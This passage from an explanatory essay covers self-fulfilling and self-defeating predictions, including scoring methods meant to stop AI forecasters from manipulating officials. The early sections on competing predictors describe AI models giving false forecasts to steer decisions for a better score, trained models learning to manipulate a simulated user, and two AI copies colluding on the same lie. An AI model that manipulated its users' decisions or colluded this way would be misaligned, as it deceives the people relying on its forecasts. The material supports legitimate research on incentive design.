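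Making the bad choice rarer means the decision-maker may have to make enormous payments. At one chance in a thousand, the multiplier is a thousand, and the possible payments grow without limit as the probability approaches zero. Hudson adds that an AI trained this way would need more and more data as the probabilities shrank, and that people often don't know exactly how likely they are to do something. The method also assumes that experts care only about their average payment, not about the risk of a huge loss.

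### Competing predictors

Hudson proposes asking at least two predictors and giving each its own score minus the average score of the others. These adjusted scores always add up to zero. If the officials choose a response whose outcome is easier to predict, the original scores of two equally accurate predictors rise by the same amount, and the gains cancel.

The officials also need a rule for conflicting forecasts. In Hudson's main version, they believe the most favourable forecast for each response and then choose the response that looks best. Suppose both AIs falsely announce a 90 per cent chance of many cases with distancing, so the officials don't order it. Each AI scores zero, but either could do better by announcing the true 25 per cent. The officials would believe that forecast and order distancing, and the honest AI would gain 0.845 while its rival lost the same amount. An AI that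 makes a bad response look good also loses to an honest rival, because the officials choose that response and see the result.

Hudson proves that when neither predictor can gain by changing only its own forecasts, the decision-maker takes the best action and every forecast for that action is honest. Predictors have no incentive to lie about the other actions, but no strict incentive to be accurate about them either. If the decision-maker chooses at random among several acceptable actions, predictors are rewarded for honesty about all of those actions. Unlike the method of Chen and colleagues, this never requires taking a terrible action. Hudson also proves that if the scoring rules treat all outcomes, all actions and all predictors equally, only zero-sum scores can create the right incentive, so developers are unlikely to create it by accident.

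The proofs assume that all the predictors know the true probabilities. If one predictor knows more than its rival about a response, it may score better when the officials choose that response, like the expert who knew about developer A. The method also relies on each AI being willing to expose the other. Two copies that both wanted an epidemic for some reason other than their scores could agree on the same lie, and each would score zero, as if both had been honest.

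Hudson tested the idea in a toy world with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated user with random preferences tended to choose the actions whose forecasts looked best. Training accounted for how each forecast affected the user's choice. Under ordinary scoring, the models became very accurate about the actions the user chose. Their accuracy across all eight actions improved at first and then dropped sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. The problem reinforced itself, because the less accurate the forecast for an action was, the more training pushed the model to steer the user away from that action. Under zero-sum scoring, accuracy across all actions and the user's benefit both kept rising.

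The models competed either with an identical copy or with a version that gave slightly different forecasts, and both kinds of competition prevented manipulation. But when a model had already learned to manipulate, only competition with the slightly different version undid this better than simply removing the incentive. That result is also some evidence that small disagreements don't ruin the method, though a toy world can't show how it would work with large ones.

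### Paying for good results, or only for errors

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij offer two remedies that need only one predictor. The simpler one rewards the predictor according to how good the outcome is for the decision-maker. If the officials value few cases at 1 and many at 0, the AI earns an average of 0.75 by forecasting honestly and 0.20 by steering the officials away from distancing.

This reward alone doesn't make the forecasts accurate, because the AI gets the same reward for any forecasts that favour distancing. Boeken and his co-authors therefore add a small score for accuracy. Distancing is worth 0.55 more than doing nothing, so if the accuracy score adds at most 0.5, the AI would always lose more by leading officials to do nothing than it could gain in accuracy. For this to work, the officials must know in advance a minimum difference in value between any two responses, and must always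 follow the forecasts.

They must also be able to write down what they value. Hudson objects that this is often difficult, and that the method can fail if an outcome changes people's values or their ability to report them honestly. The method also loses much of the appeal of an oracle AI, because it rewards the AI for particular outcomes.

The other remedy keeps the AI indifferent to outcomes. If an event has probability f and the forecast is p, the expected squared error is

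(p − f)² + f(1 − f).

As in the quadratic score, the first term comes from inaccuracy, and steering the outcome improves the score by reducing the second term. Boeken and his co-authors estimate the second term from the data and subtract it, so that they score only the first.

To do this, the officials need several independent cases after the same forecast, with at least two for each response that occurs. Suppose the AI forecasts a 25 per cent chance of many cases with distancing, 20 similar towns order it, and 6 of them have many cases. The observed share is 30 per cent, and the estimated penalty is

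(0.30 − 0.25)² − (0.30 × 0.70)/19,

or about −0.009. A single estimate can be negative, but over many repetitions the average equals (p − f)², which is zero for an honest forecast. A country facing one epidemic can't calculate this penalty.

The table compares the honest pair of predictions with the false claim that distancing leaves a 90 per cent chance of many cases. All figures are expected values based on Boeken's two probabilities.

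| How the officials score the AI | Honest pair | False claim about distancing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary quadratic score | 0.625 | 0.680 |
| Random choice, with the score divided by its probability | 1.305 | 0.460 |
| Quadratic score minus that of an honest rival | 0 | −0.845 |
| Value of the result plus a small accuracy score | 1.156 | 0.620 |
| Penalty for forecast error alone | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows a weakness of penalising only forecast error. The AI no longer gains by lying about distancing, but it doesn't lose either, because the claim goes untested if nobody orders distancing. The officials could still get bad advice from an AI with a perfect score. If every response has some chance of occurring, the penalty makes honesty strictly best when predicting the result of each one, so it works best when the response is sometimes chosen at random.

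### How detailed the list must be

All these methods depend on the list of responses, and one item on the list may really be several responses. Hudson gives the example of a professor who asks for a forecast for each nearby restaurant but doesn't specify what he would order. If the forecast is that he won't enjoy his lunch at one of them, he may go there anyway and order something cheap. The forecast has then affected what he eats even though his choice of restaurant is fixed.

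The traveller could make the same mistake. If he hears that he will catch the train by leaving before six, he may leave at ten to six, walk slowly, and miss it. Officials who read "25 per cent with distancing" may order distancing but keep the schools open because the figure looks reassuring. The forecast then affects the outcome by changing how strict the distancing is, as well as whether officials order it, so the forecaster has to treat strict and lax distancing as separate responses.

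Even ten measures that officials can each take or not take produce a list of 1,024 combinations. Hudson shows that a decision-maker can find the best one without comparing them all. The predictors forecast what will happen if the search continues in each half of the list, and the decision-maker keeps the half with the better forecast. Ten such steps leave a single combination. One comparison is enough if the decision-maker first asks a predictor which combination they will end up choosing, then compares that one with all the rest together. These results again assume that the predictors know the true probabilities.

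Checking the forecasts requires many cases of each response, however quickly the best response can be found. If 2,000 towns each chose one of the 1,024 combinations at random, a typical combination would have about two towns. That is barely enough to calculate the penalty for forecast error and far too few to tell whether a forecast of 25 per cent was right. A shorter list would give officials more cases of each response, but each response would cover more possible actions, so the forecast could have more influence on what officials did within it.

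## Warnings that are useful because they do not come true

Officials who order distancing after a forecast of many Covid-19 cases hope the forecast will turn out wrong. Most people who issue warnings also hope to be wrong. Staying true is neither necessary nor sufficient for a prediction to be useful.

In this section, a prediction is useful if announcing it leaves people better off, and harmful if announcing it leaves them worse off. Either kind may or may not come true, so there are four combinations.

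| | Stays true once announced | Becomes false once announced |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | An astronomer predicts an eclipse, and people buy filters to protect their eyes. | A forecaster predicts that a flood will drown people in a village, and everybody leaves in time. |
| Harmful | A newspaper predicts a run on a sound bank, and depositors withdraw their money. | A guide predicts that nobody will get hurt on an icy path, and walkers stop watching their feet. |

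The flood warning contains two predictions, that the river will flood the village tonight and that people will drown. The warning doesn't affect the river, so the first prediction stays true, but the second becomes false because the villagers act on the warning.

Fybish and Susnjak describe models that predict which patients will soon be back in hospital after going home. A high score prompts follow-up care, and if the care works, the patient stays at home and the prediction fails. In Khosrowi and van Basshuysen's *Making a Murderer*, a court imprisons a defendant because a program rates him likely to reoffend. He does reoffend, but mainly because of what prison did to him, so the rating was correct but also harmed him.

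In *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, Zezulka and Genin give an example, based on a study from Pittsburgh, of a harmful prediction that becomes false. A model predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma than for those without it, because hospitals had always sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, where they did well. If doctors had used the model to decide whom to send home, they would have sent the asthmatics home, and more of them would have died. Zezulka and Genin conclude that if a model rates somebody as high-risk, we usually want the rating to prove itself wrong, whereas a low-risk rating should help to make itself true.

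### What staying true can cost

Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that somebody in the village will drown if nobody issues a forecast. Every ten points of announced probability lower that chance by 9.5 points, up to an announcement of 40 per cent, when everybody who can leave does. Announcing 40 per cent therefore cuts the chance of a drowning to 2 per cent. The forecast is far too high once people have responded to it, but it makes the villagers much safer.

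The only figure that stays true once announced is about 20.5 per cent. An AI that had to announce that figure would persuade only about half of those who could leave to do so, and a death would be ten times as likely as after the "wrong" forecast.

Zezulka and Genin make the same objection with the asthmatics. They imagine gamblers betting on which patients will die, and doctors who start to follow the bets. If the gamblers rate asthmatics as low-risk, doctors send them home and more die than predicted, but if they rate them as high-risk, doctors treat them intensively and fewer die than predicted. To win, the gamblers must announce a middling risk that leaves the doctors unsure what to do, so that the patients get middling results. The bets are then accurate, but the asthmatics are worse off than if the gamblers had rated them as high-risk.

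The forecaster in the flood example can avoid this choice with a conditional prediction. "There is a 40 per cent chance that somebody will drown if people stay" remains true when they leave. But a short broadcast may leave out the condition, or listeners may forget it.

### Election forecasts and turnout

All of this assumes that people change what they do when they hear a forecast. Researchers have tested this assumption most directly for elections, the subject of Simon's 1954 example, in which supporters stay home because their candidate seems safe.

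Many forecasters now publish a candidate's chance of winning as well as her expected share of the vote, and the two figures can look very different. In *Projecting Confidence* (2020), Westwood, Messing and Lelkes described an invented Senate race to 4,151 Americans. Those who read that their preferred candidate would get 55 per cent of the vote expected her to get 56.5 per cent. Those who read the equivalent chance of winning, 87 per cent, expected her to get 64.6 per cent of the vote. About 93 per cent of each group said they would vote, though saying so takes less effort than voting.

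In each of five rounds of their second study, 1,171 people joined one of two teams and decided whether to vote. Voting cost a player $1 and, the researchers said, raised the team's chance of winning. Members of the winning team gained $2 and members of the losing team lost $2. Before deciding, players saw a forecast that the researchers had drawn at random. When a team's forecast chance of winning was 20 points away from even, voting fell by 3.4 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1), and at 40 points it fell by 6.9 per cent. The forecast vote share had no detectable effect.

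This effect was measured in a game rather than in real elections. Westwood and colleagues suggest that forecasts may also have helped decide the 2016 presidential election. Forecasters gave Hillary Clinton a 70 to 99 per cent chance of winning, and she lost Michigan by 0.2 per cent and Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by less than 1 per cent. In the game, it made no detectable difference whether a player's own team was ahead or behind, so a forecast would change the result only if it reached or convinced more voters on one side. Westwood and colleagues show that the forecasting websites had left-leaning audiences, and that people who expect an easy win are about 2.5 per cent less likely to vote. Their suggestion is plausible, but they don't show that the forecasts kept those people at home.

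Experiments in real elections have given mixed results. Westwood and colleagues cite research in which news of a closer race raised turnout when people heard it by telephone but not when they received it on a postcard. *One in a Million* (Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments. Before the 2010 elections for governor, the researchers studied more than 16,000 voters in 13 states, showing some the closest recent poll and others the most lopsided one. The close poll made people think a very close result was more likely, but official records showed no effect on whether they voted. In 2014 the researchers sent similar information on postcards to about 80,000 households and followed 1.38 million voters, most of whom received nothing. They could rule out an increase in turnout of more than 0.8 percentage points from a close poll compared with a lopsided one.

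These results may be compatible with the game's, because Gerber and colleagues used polls, which report vote shares, and vote shares had no detectable effect in the game either. Neither team tested whether a published *chance of winning* changes turnout in a real election.

More conclusive news may have a larger effect. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after exit polls were released. By then, voters had good reason to think the election was decided. But Gerber and colleagues caution that politicians may respond to such polls too, for example by campaigning less, so voters' own reactions may not explain the whole drop.

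### Epidemics, scores and schools

The evidence that epidemic warnings prevent what they predict is weaker than the idea's appeal might suggest. Many Covid-19 models projected exponential growth, but cases often grew only linearly. Ortmann's *Performative Paternalism* (2025) cites Friedman and colleagues, who attribute much of the difference to people changing their behaviour in response to published projections. Van Basshuysen's *Performative Power in Science* reports that people also began to keep their distance before governments ordered them to.

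Both observations fit the idea that the projections made people more careful. But people were also hearing about deaths and full hospitals, and no comparison group heard that news without the projections, so we can't tell from the case numbers alone how much of the change the projections caused. Ortmann notes that a modeller whose projection was bad could defend it the same way, by saying it would have come true if nobody had reacted.

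Researchers can separate the effect of a prediction from its quality by announcing predictions that have no basis. In the best-known example, published in 1968, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told teachers at an elementary school that a test had identified children who were about to make remarkable progress. In fact, they had picked about 20 per cent of the children at random. Eight months later, those children had gained more on an IQ test than the others. Researchers still argue about how large the effect is, but because the children were chosen at random, their abilities can't easily explain the difference.

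People can also change their behaviour to match a computer's predictions about them. In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, Bauer and Gill (2023) ran an experiment with five conditions to see what happens when people learn how an algorithm has scored them. Some of the scores were badly wrong, and people who saw them changed their behaviour to match. Bauer and Gill suggest that the score may serve as an anchor, from which people adjust too little, or as an excuse to behave less generously. Some participants in the 2026 experiment with one or two boxes also moved towards an AI's predictions. These studies don't show how strongly a published AI forecast would influence depositors or voters.

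A warning system can also be accurate without changing outcomes much. Wisconsin gives its public schools computer-generated estimates of which students are likely to drop out, so that staff can help them. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) evaluated the system with nearly a decade of data in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*. It ranked students accurately by risk, but they could not rule out that it had no effect on graduation.

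A warning that a student may not graduate is supposed to prompt help that prevents that outcome. If staff could help every student with a high risk score to graduate, the scores would look less and less accurate, so a warning system's continued accuracy may be a sign that little has changed. It isn't proof, because a student whose risk falls from 40 to 35 per cent with help has benefited but still belongs near the top of the list.

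Perdomo and colleagues also question how much a separate prediction for each student adds where inequality largely determines who graduates. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that in a state as segregated as Wisconsin, data on whole schools or districts predict dropping out just as reliably and give officials a more practical way to raise graduation rates. A state could send money and training to a struggling school without deciding which of its students are at risk.

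### Mistakes that come true

Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with predictions that change their own outcomes. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, worry most about the ones that make themselves true. These predictions can have bad outcomes, and they also hide any mistakes that went into them, because nobody investigates a forecast that turned out right. They call such mistakes "errors without error signals".

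They illustrate this with a city whose police use software to predict where crime will be high. A faulty update makes the predictions random, and nobody notices. Three captains use them for a month:

- Captain Deployment sends extra officers to the predicted areas. The officers record more crime there, so the predictions seem to come true.
- Captain Rotation gives each of her officers a turn in the predicted areas, but patrols every area as heavily as before. Recorded crime does not match the predictions.
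- Captain Avoidance sends officers away from the predicted areas to spare them stress. They record less crime there, so the predictions fail.

All three received equally worthless predictions, but only Captain Deployment has no reason to suspect this. She may trust the software more next month. If its designers then train it on the crime figures from her area, the results of the fault will carry over into its later predictions.

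King and Mertens add that such cases make it hard to hold anyone responsible. If residents ask why the police recorded so much crime in their street, the data scientists can reply that they only predicted it, and the captain can reply that she only relied on the prediction. Both treat the crime rate as a fact that their work doesn't affect. *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* (2025) argues that predictions that shape their outcomes create new responsibilities for developers and regulators, and that AI ethics researchers have given such predictions little attention.

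This argument counts against judging an AI only by whether its announcements stay true. In the earlier bank example, a forecast of either 10 or 90 per cent would be exactly right if announced. If an AI announced a 90 per cent chance of a run at each of a thousand sound banks, and about 900 then suffered one, its record would be excellent. King and Mertens note that a controlled study can expose the problem by including cases where nobody uses the predictions, but that people often need a forecast before there is time for a study. Armstrong's counterfactual oracle would routinely produce cases where nobody uses the prediction, because its random device would sometimes erase the answer.

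King and Mertens make a more doubtful claim about cases where everyone in a group knows how the forecast was chosen. If all the depositors know that an AI chose its forecast because announcing it would make it true, they think it no longer works as a genuine prediction, only as a step towards the outcome. Yet a depositor who knows this still has good reason to believe the figure of 10 per cent, as long as she expects the others to rely on it too. Drivers similarly keep to one side of the road because they expect other drivers to do the same. The announcement can still be accurate, whether or not we call it a prediction.

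### Forecasts that both sides can use

Zezulka and Genin object to forecasts that tend to fulfil themselves and to forecasts that experts choose for their good effects. They want public bodies to predict what will happen under each available decision, mainly because people who disagree about what a government should do can still argue productively if they share an estimate of each option's effects. A shared estimate can be a *public reason*, a consideration that people with different values can all accept as relevant.

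In one example, an employment office has too few places on its training courses. Some policymakers want to save the places for workers at moderate risk of long-term unemployment, because they think training the others is a waste. Their opponents want them to go to those at highest risk. A forecast that a worker is "at high risk" doesn't settle this dispute, because it could mean that he will stay unemployed whatever the office does, or that he will stay unemployed unless it helps him.

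Suppose two workers each have an 80 per cent risk of unemployment without training, and training would lower the first worker's risk to 50 per cent and the second's to 78. With all four figures, it is clear that the first worker has much more to gain, whether the priority is efficiency or helping the people in greatest need. In an earlier study of Swiss data, Zezulka and Genin estimated both outcomes for each worker. Training tended to help high-risk workers more, so giving them the places would narrow the gap between men and women without raising overall unemployment. People who prioritise efficiency and people who prioritise need could both accept that policy, but an ordinary risk score would not have revealed it.

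These are conditional predictions, so, as described earlier, they can fail if the announcement affects the outcome other than through the decision. For example, a patient who overhears his own forecast may become so alarmed that treatment works less well. Zezulka and Genin accept this, and therefore assume that only the decision-makers see the figures, or that somebody communicates them sensitively. That assumption is realistic for one patient's risk of death, but it is harder to combine with an open public debate about a bank, where the people whose reactions matter are also entitled to hear the reasons.

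### Who has the influence

Van Basshuysen thinks the problem is the concentration of influence, not influence as such. How much a prediction changes events depends on how many people it reaches, how many of them accept it, and how much it matters to them. If he predicted that a bank would fail tomorrow, almost nobody would react, but the same prediction from a famous economic institute might start a run. He objects when one group of experts gains more influence than the quality of its work deserves.

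On this view, reducing the effect of every forecast would be a mistake. If a poor forecast dominates the news, it may be better for rival forecasts to become more influential, even if people then react more to forecasts overall. Van Basshuysen thinks that scientists should be responsible for the quality of what they publish and try to avoid very harmful effects, but that a democratic society should share responsibility for how much influence their work has.

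This matters for AI because one system can answer the same question for millions of people. If they come to trust it more than human forecasters, its forecasts will affect outcomes more, whether they are right or wrong. Having several systems would help if their mistakes differed, but less if they were all trained on similar data or reacted to one another like the two newspapers' oracles, which could both settle on a chance of failure near 90 per cent for a bank that might easily have survived.

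### Shading a forecast to get a good result

If a false forecast can save lives, a forecaster might deliberately announce a figure she doesn't believe. Ortmann discusses several philosophers who defend using models to bring about good outcomes. One of their arguments compares an epidemic modeller to a doctor who warns a patient that his habits may kill him. The doctor wants the warning to change his behaviour, and nobody thinks she is incompetent just because she can't say exactly when he would otherwise have died.

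But this doctor believes her warning, which amounts to "if you live more healthily, you will live longer" and stays true if he takes her advice. The comparison supports issuing warnings to change behaviour, but not exaggerating them.

The philosophers Eric Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard deny that changing behaviour can be a legitimate purpose for a model. They think scientists who build models for this purpose impose their own values while claiming only to report the facts. Ortmann replies that influence need not involve deceit and is sometimes unavoidable. An economist who expects a bank run may cause it by saying so, but if she keeps quiet, she leaves depositors without a warning. She has to do one or the other, so at least one of them must be justifiable.

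A further, practical objection to shading is that people stop believing the forecaster. Zezulka and Genin imagine a case in Graz, Austria, where caseworkers save training places for people at moderate risk. The modellers want more women to get training, so they label more unemployed women as moderate risks. This works until the caseworkers notice that the scores have shifted. They suspect the scores are now too low and start saving places for people labelled low-risk, who are more often men. The modellers had planned around the caseworkers' usual response to scores without considering how they would react to being steered.

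The flood example shows how much harm this can do. Suppose the forecaster doubles her estimates for several years, and the villagers learn to halve whatever she announces. One night she announces her real estimate, 40 per cent. They treat it as 20 per cent, too few of them leave, and the chance of a death is 21 per cent instead of 2. She could get them to treat the risk as 40 per cent by announcing 80. But on a night when her estimate was 60 per cent, she would have to announce 120, which is impossible, so she could no longer distinguish the worst nights from the merely bad ones.

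These cases are invented, so they don't show how quickly real people lose trust. Honest warnings can lose it too. Ortmann reports the concern that Covid-19 models lost credibility because they kept overestimating cases, even when they did so because people had heeded them. A villager who evacuated three times, and each time came home to find that nobody had drowned, may struggle to tell an honest forecaster from one who exaggerates. He could tell them apart more easily if each had also predicted how high the river would rise, since evacuating doesn't affect that.

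## Judging a prediction after people have reacted to it

If a forecaster warns of a flood and nobody drowns, some villagers may thank her for saving lives while others call her an alarmist, and the outcome fits both opinions. A prediction that comes true can be just as hard to interpret. In *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, Kopec (2011) imagines an economist whose worthless theories imply that a sound bank will soon collapse. He publishes the prediction, and the bank collapses because its customers hurry to withdraw their savings. His prediction came true, but that is hardly a reason to trust his theories.

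### What makes a prediction reflexive

Philosophers call a prediction *reflexive* if announcing it helps to make it true or false. In 1963 Roger Buck set out four conditions for this, which Harel quotes. In simpler words, they are:

- The prediction would have had the opposite truth value if its author had made the opposite choice about publishing it.
- That choice led people to hold beliefs that mattered to the outcome.
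- People believed the prediction and acted on it, or would have done so if they had heard it.
- Something about the publication or its effects was abnormal, or at least unexpected.

Without the last condition, far more public forecasts would count as reflexive. If a museum publishes an attendance forecast with its programme every January, the forecast probably brings in a few visitors each year. The museum's method already allows for them, so nobody would call it a fluke of publicity if this year's forecast came true.

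In *Comments on Professor Roger Buck's Paper "Reflexive Predictions"*, Grünbaum (1963) accepted this distinction between normal and abnormal conditions. He also credited Buck with showing how social scientists can cope with "spurious confirmation" and "spurious disconfirmation". The bank's collapse spuriously confirms a bad theory, while the wheat growers' switch to other crops spuriously disconfirms what may be a good one.

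Buck's first condition suggests that we can discount both effects by judging a theory on what would have happened if its prediction had stayed private. The wheat economist would then pass and the bank economist would fail. But once a prediction is public, nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

Merton had claimed that only human affairs are open to such effects, and Buck and Grünbaum disagreed about whether this was true. In 1956 Grünbaum offered a counterexample from fire control. A computer tracking a missile predicts that the missile will miss its target on its present course. The computer sends this information to the missile as new instructions, and the missile turns and hits the target. The prediction is false because the computer passed it on. Buck replied that the missile obeys orders and has no beliefs to act on, so his conditions exclude it. Grünbaum answered that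 he had been attacking Merton's definition, not Buck's, and Buck concluded that they had been talking past each other.

Whichever definition we use, engineers who scored the computer only on whether its announced predictions came true would record a failure whenever a correction worked and a success whenever the steering jammed.

George Romanos dropped the requirement about belief in 1973 and tied his definition to the testing of theories. Suppose a theory implies that a bank will collapse. On his account, the prediction is self-fulfilling if another well-accepted theory, perhaps about how depositors react to bad news, implies that announcing the prediction is enough to cause the collapse. Mary Vetterling largely accepted this definition in 1976. She pointed out that Buck had settled his dispute with Grünbaum by definition, because he had written "social actors" into his conditions.

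Kopec corrected two mistakes in Romanos's account. A prediction can be self-fulfilling even if nobody has a theory that explains why. And a prediction isn't self-fulfilling if the event would have happened anyway, even if the announcement was enough to cause it.

Kopec also thought that "enough to cause" was too strict. In his example, Smith leads Jones by nine votes, and ten undecided voters will each toss a coin. Jones can win only if all ten coins favour him, a chance of about one in a thousand. An analyst then announces on television that Jones will win, and 18 people who had not planned to vote turn out for him. Now Jones loses only if all ten coins go against him. The announcement has almost reversed the odds, but Jones could still lose, so a definition that requires certainty would not count it. He therefore asks only whether an announcement changes the probability of the event.

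### What a successful prediction shows about the theory

Kopec uses a smaller election to show that announcing a prediction can change how much its success counts as evidence. Three people, A, B and C, vote for candidate X or candidate Y. An analyst theorizes that A will vote for X, and therefore predicts that X will win. If the voters don't hear the prediction, each decides by tossing a fair coin.

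If X wins, we can check whether this supports the theory by dividing the probability of the win if the theory is true by its probability if the theory is false. A ratio above 1 is evidence for the theory, and a ratio below 1 is evidence against it. Without an announcement, if A votes for X, X loses only if both other coins favour Y, so X has a 75 per cent chance of winning. If A votes for Y, X needs both other votes, so its chance is 25 per cent and the ratio is 3.

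The table shows how the ratio changes if the voters hear the prediction over a loudspeaker. (The last row and the last column are additions to Kopec's figures.)

| Effect of the announcement | X wins if A votes for X | X wins if A votes for Y | Ratio | Chance that A voted for X, given that X won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No announcement | 75% | 25% | 3 | 75% |
| B votes for X, while A and C still toss coins | 100% | 50% | 2 | 67% |
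| A tosses first and tells the others, who both vote for X only if A votes for Y | 75% | 100% | 0.75 | 43% |
| A tosses first and tells the others, who both vote for X only if A votes for X | 100% | 25% | 4 | 80% |
| B and C both vote for X | 100% | 100% | 1 | 50% |

Every announcement in the table makes X more likely to win, so each prediction is self-fulfilling in Kopec's sense. Yet X's victory can be weaker evidence for the theory than usual, stronger evidence, no evidence at all, or evidence against it, depending on whether people's reaction helps the prediction more when the theory is true or when it is false. In the third row, B and C keep the prediction from failing only when the theory behind it is wrong, so a success should make the analyst doubt his theory.

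Kopec admits that his examples are unrealistic, but they refute the idea that we can correct for an announcement just by trusting every success a little less. The analyst can't tell how much to adjust, or even in which direction, without knowing how the voters react.

His method is for predictions that either come true or fail. He notes that a forecast such as "a 90 per cent chance that X will win" would need a scoring rule instead, and guesses that similar problems would arise. Oesterheld and colleagues have since confirmed part of that guess for AIs trained with scoring rules.

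### Comparing a theory's record before and after publication

Harel defines *self-defeating reactivity* by comparing a theory's predictions of the same quantity in two periods, so that the test doesn't depend on what would have happened otherwise. Reactivity is self-defeating if the earlier prediction was true but the later one was false, people's belief in the later prediction explains how they reacted, and their reaction was enough to make it false.

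An agricultural economist could apply this to his wheat forecasts. If his theory predicted the right price for several harvests before he published it and the wrong price afterwards, the growers' reaction is a likely cause. If it was wrong before he published it, their reaction can't explain those early errors.

Harel distinguishes three kinds of reaction. A *weak* reaction is predictable, and the people reacting don't care whether the prediction comes true. Wheat growers who only want a good price react this way. A *strong* reaction is unpredictable because it is inventive. In his example, a physicist correctly calculates that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 100 days and that no existing technology can stop it. An engineer hears this and invents one that can. A *vicious* reaction aims to falsify the prediction.

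Bob reacted viciously out of pure contrariness, but Harel describes people who do so for money. In his example, a government economist sets the price of wheat and predicts how much farmers will grow at that price. The farmers think the price is too low, so they deliberately grow less than he predicted. They lose money that year, but the shortage makes him look incompetent, and the minister may raise the price. Harel suggests that such plans could explain some of the shortages that follow price controls, though he grants that there are other explanations and that firms would hide such a plan. If Harel is right, a forecaster's failures may partly reflect how much other people gain by discrediting him.

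The asteroid example also bears on Merton's claim, since the failed prediction comes from physics. Harel adds a real case from zoology. Some decades ago, many scientists expected the snow leopard to die out soon. Governments and conservation groups worked to protect it, and in 2017 the International Union for Conservation of Nature stopped classing it as endangered. People's reactions can therefore falsify predictions about animals and asteroids as well as people.

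Comparing two periods is useful, but it doesn't fully let Harel avoid estimating what the price of wheat would have been if the growers had planted as usual. His definition requires that their reaction caused the forecast to fail, but a drought in the year after publication would also raise the price and make the forecast fail.

### An accurate model that harms patients

Hospitals have the same problem with models that predict patient outcomes, because doctors use the predictions to decide whom to treat. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows how a model can still look accurate while its use harms patients.

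In their example, a medical centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so experts advise using it less. The centre decides to keep it for the patients who are likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the centre now gives it only to patients it doesn't help.

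Some invented numbers show what happens to the model's record. Suppose there are 500 patients of each kind.

| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 300 of 500 | 300 of 500 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 200 of 500 | 100 of 500 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The AUC, or "area under the curve", measures discrimination, meaning how well a model ranks patients. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor has a better score than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. It rises because the deaths of another 100 people have made the two groups differ more.

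In this result, "accurate" means only that the model still ranks patients well. Its probabilities are no longer right, since it predicted 40 per cent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20 per cent of them survived. A calibration check would show that something had changed.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their results for a simple setting with two groups of patients, where the mix of patients stays the same. Doctors used to treat everybody or nobody, and they now treat only the group whose predicted probability is above a threshold. If a higher probability means better prospects and the treatment never makes anyone's prospects worse, the AUC can't fall after deployment, however good or bad the model was.

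In this setting, only one group's treatment changes, so a change in AUC shows whether that group is better or worse off. Whether a rise means the group is better or worse off depends on what doctors did before.

| Who gets treatment under the model | Who got it before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the best prospects | Everybody | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with the best prospects | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
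| Patients at the highest risk | Everybody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at the highest risk | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |

A hospital that withdrew every model whose AUC fell would sometimes withdraw one that was saving lives. In simulations, some harmful models had a rising AUC even without extreme treatment effects, and in some settings the AUC rose by more than 0.1. But real hospitals rarely treated everybody or nobody, and van Amsterdam and colleagues leave more varied policies to later work. They recommend the table only for checking whether a model already used without a proper trial may have done harm.

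### When the probabilities stay right

Their other result concerns calibration. Suppose a model's probabilities matched the outcomes in the old records and also match the outcomes after doctors start using it. Then for each group of patients, either doctors treat the group as they did before, or the change in treatment makes no difference to the outcome. Outcomes are the same as in the old records, so in that sense the model is useless for deciding on treatment.

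The proof by van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in a preprint of the same title, assumes that each risk score belongs to a single group of patients. Otherwise, opposite changes in risk can cancel out. Suppose 1,000 patients have a predicted risk of 30 per cent, and doctors give them a drug that lowers the risk to 20 per cent for half of them and raises it to 40 per cent for the rest. There are still 300 events, such as heart attacks, so the model looks perfectly calibrated even though the drug has helped 500 people and harmed 500.

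Matching the old records can also hide a missed opportunity. Suppose a different drug halves the risk for everyone, and the forecast of 30 per cent comes from records that predate it. Two hospitals each use the forecast for 1,000 such patients. Doctors at Hospital A would not have thought of giving the drug, but the forecast alarms them and they give it to everybody. Doctors at Hospital B would have given it to everybody, but the drug is scarce, and because of the forecast they save it for patients with better prospects.

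| Per 1,000 patients | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Events predicted | 300 | 300 |
| Events when doctors see the forecast | 150 | 300 |
| Events if doctors had not seen it | 300 | 150 |
| How the forecast looks afterwards | Twice too high | Exactly right |
| Effect of the forecast on these patients | 150 fewer events | 150 more events |

Van Amsterdam and colleagues would not call the forecast at Hospital B harmful, because they compare outcomes with the old records, and these patients do no worse than patients did then. Compared with what the doctors would otherwise have done, it causes 150 events. (Hospital B may have used the scarce doses to help other patients, which would have to count in its favour.)

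Retraining would make things worse at Hospital A. The new records show a risk of 15 per cent, so the retrained model would predict that. If doctors give the drug only to patients above 20 per cent, they would stop giving it, and the risk would return to 30 per cent. No figure would stay right once announced, as with the extra lane on the bridge.

The danger at Hospital B is that nobody learns anything new. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar case with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose a hospital denies ECMO to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10 per cent, and the model puts certain stem-cell transplant patients below that cutoff. Their survival may then get worse because they never receive ECMO, and the hospital's records won't show whether the technology has improved enough to save them.

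### Withholding the forecast at random

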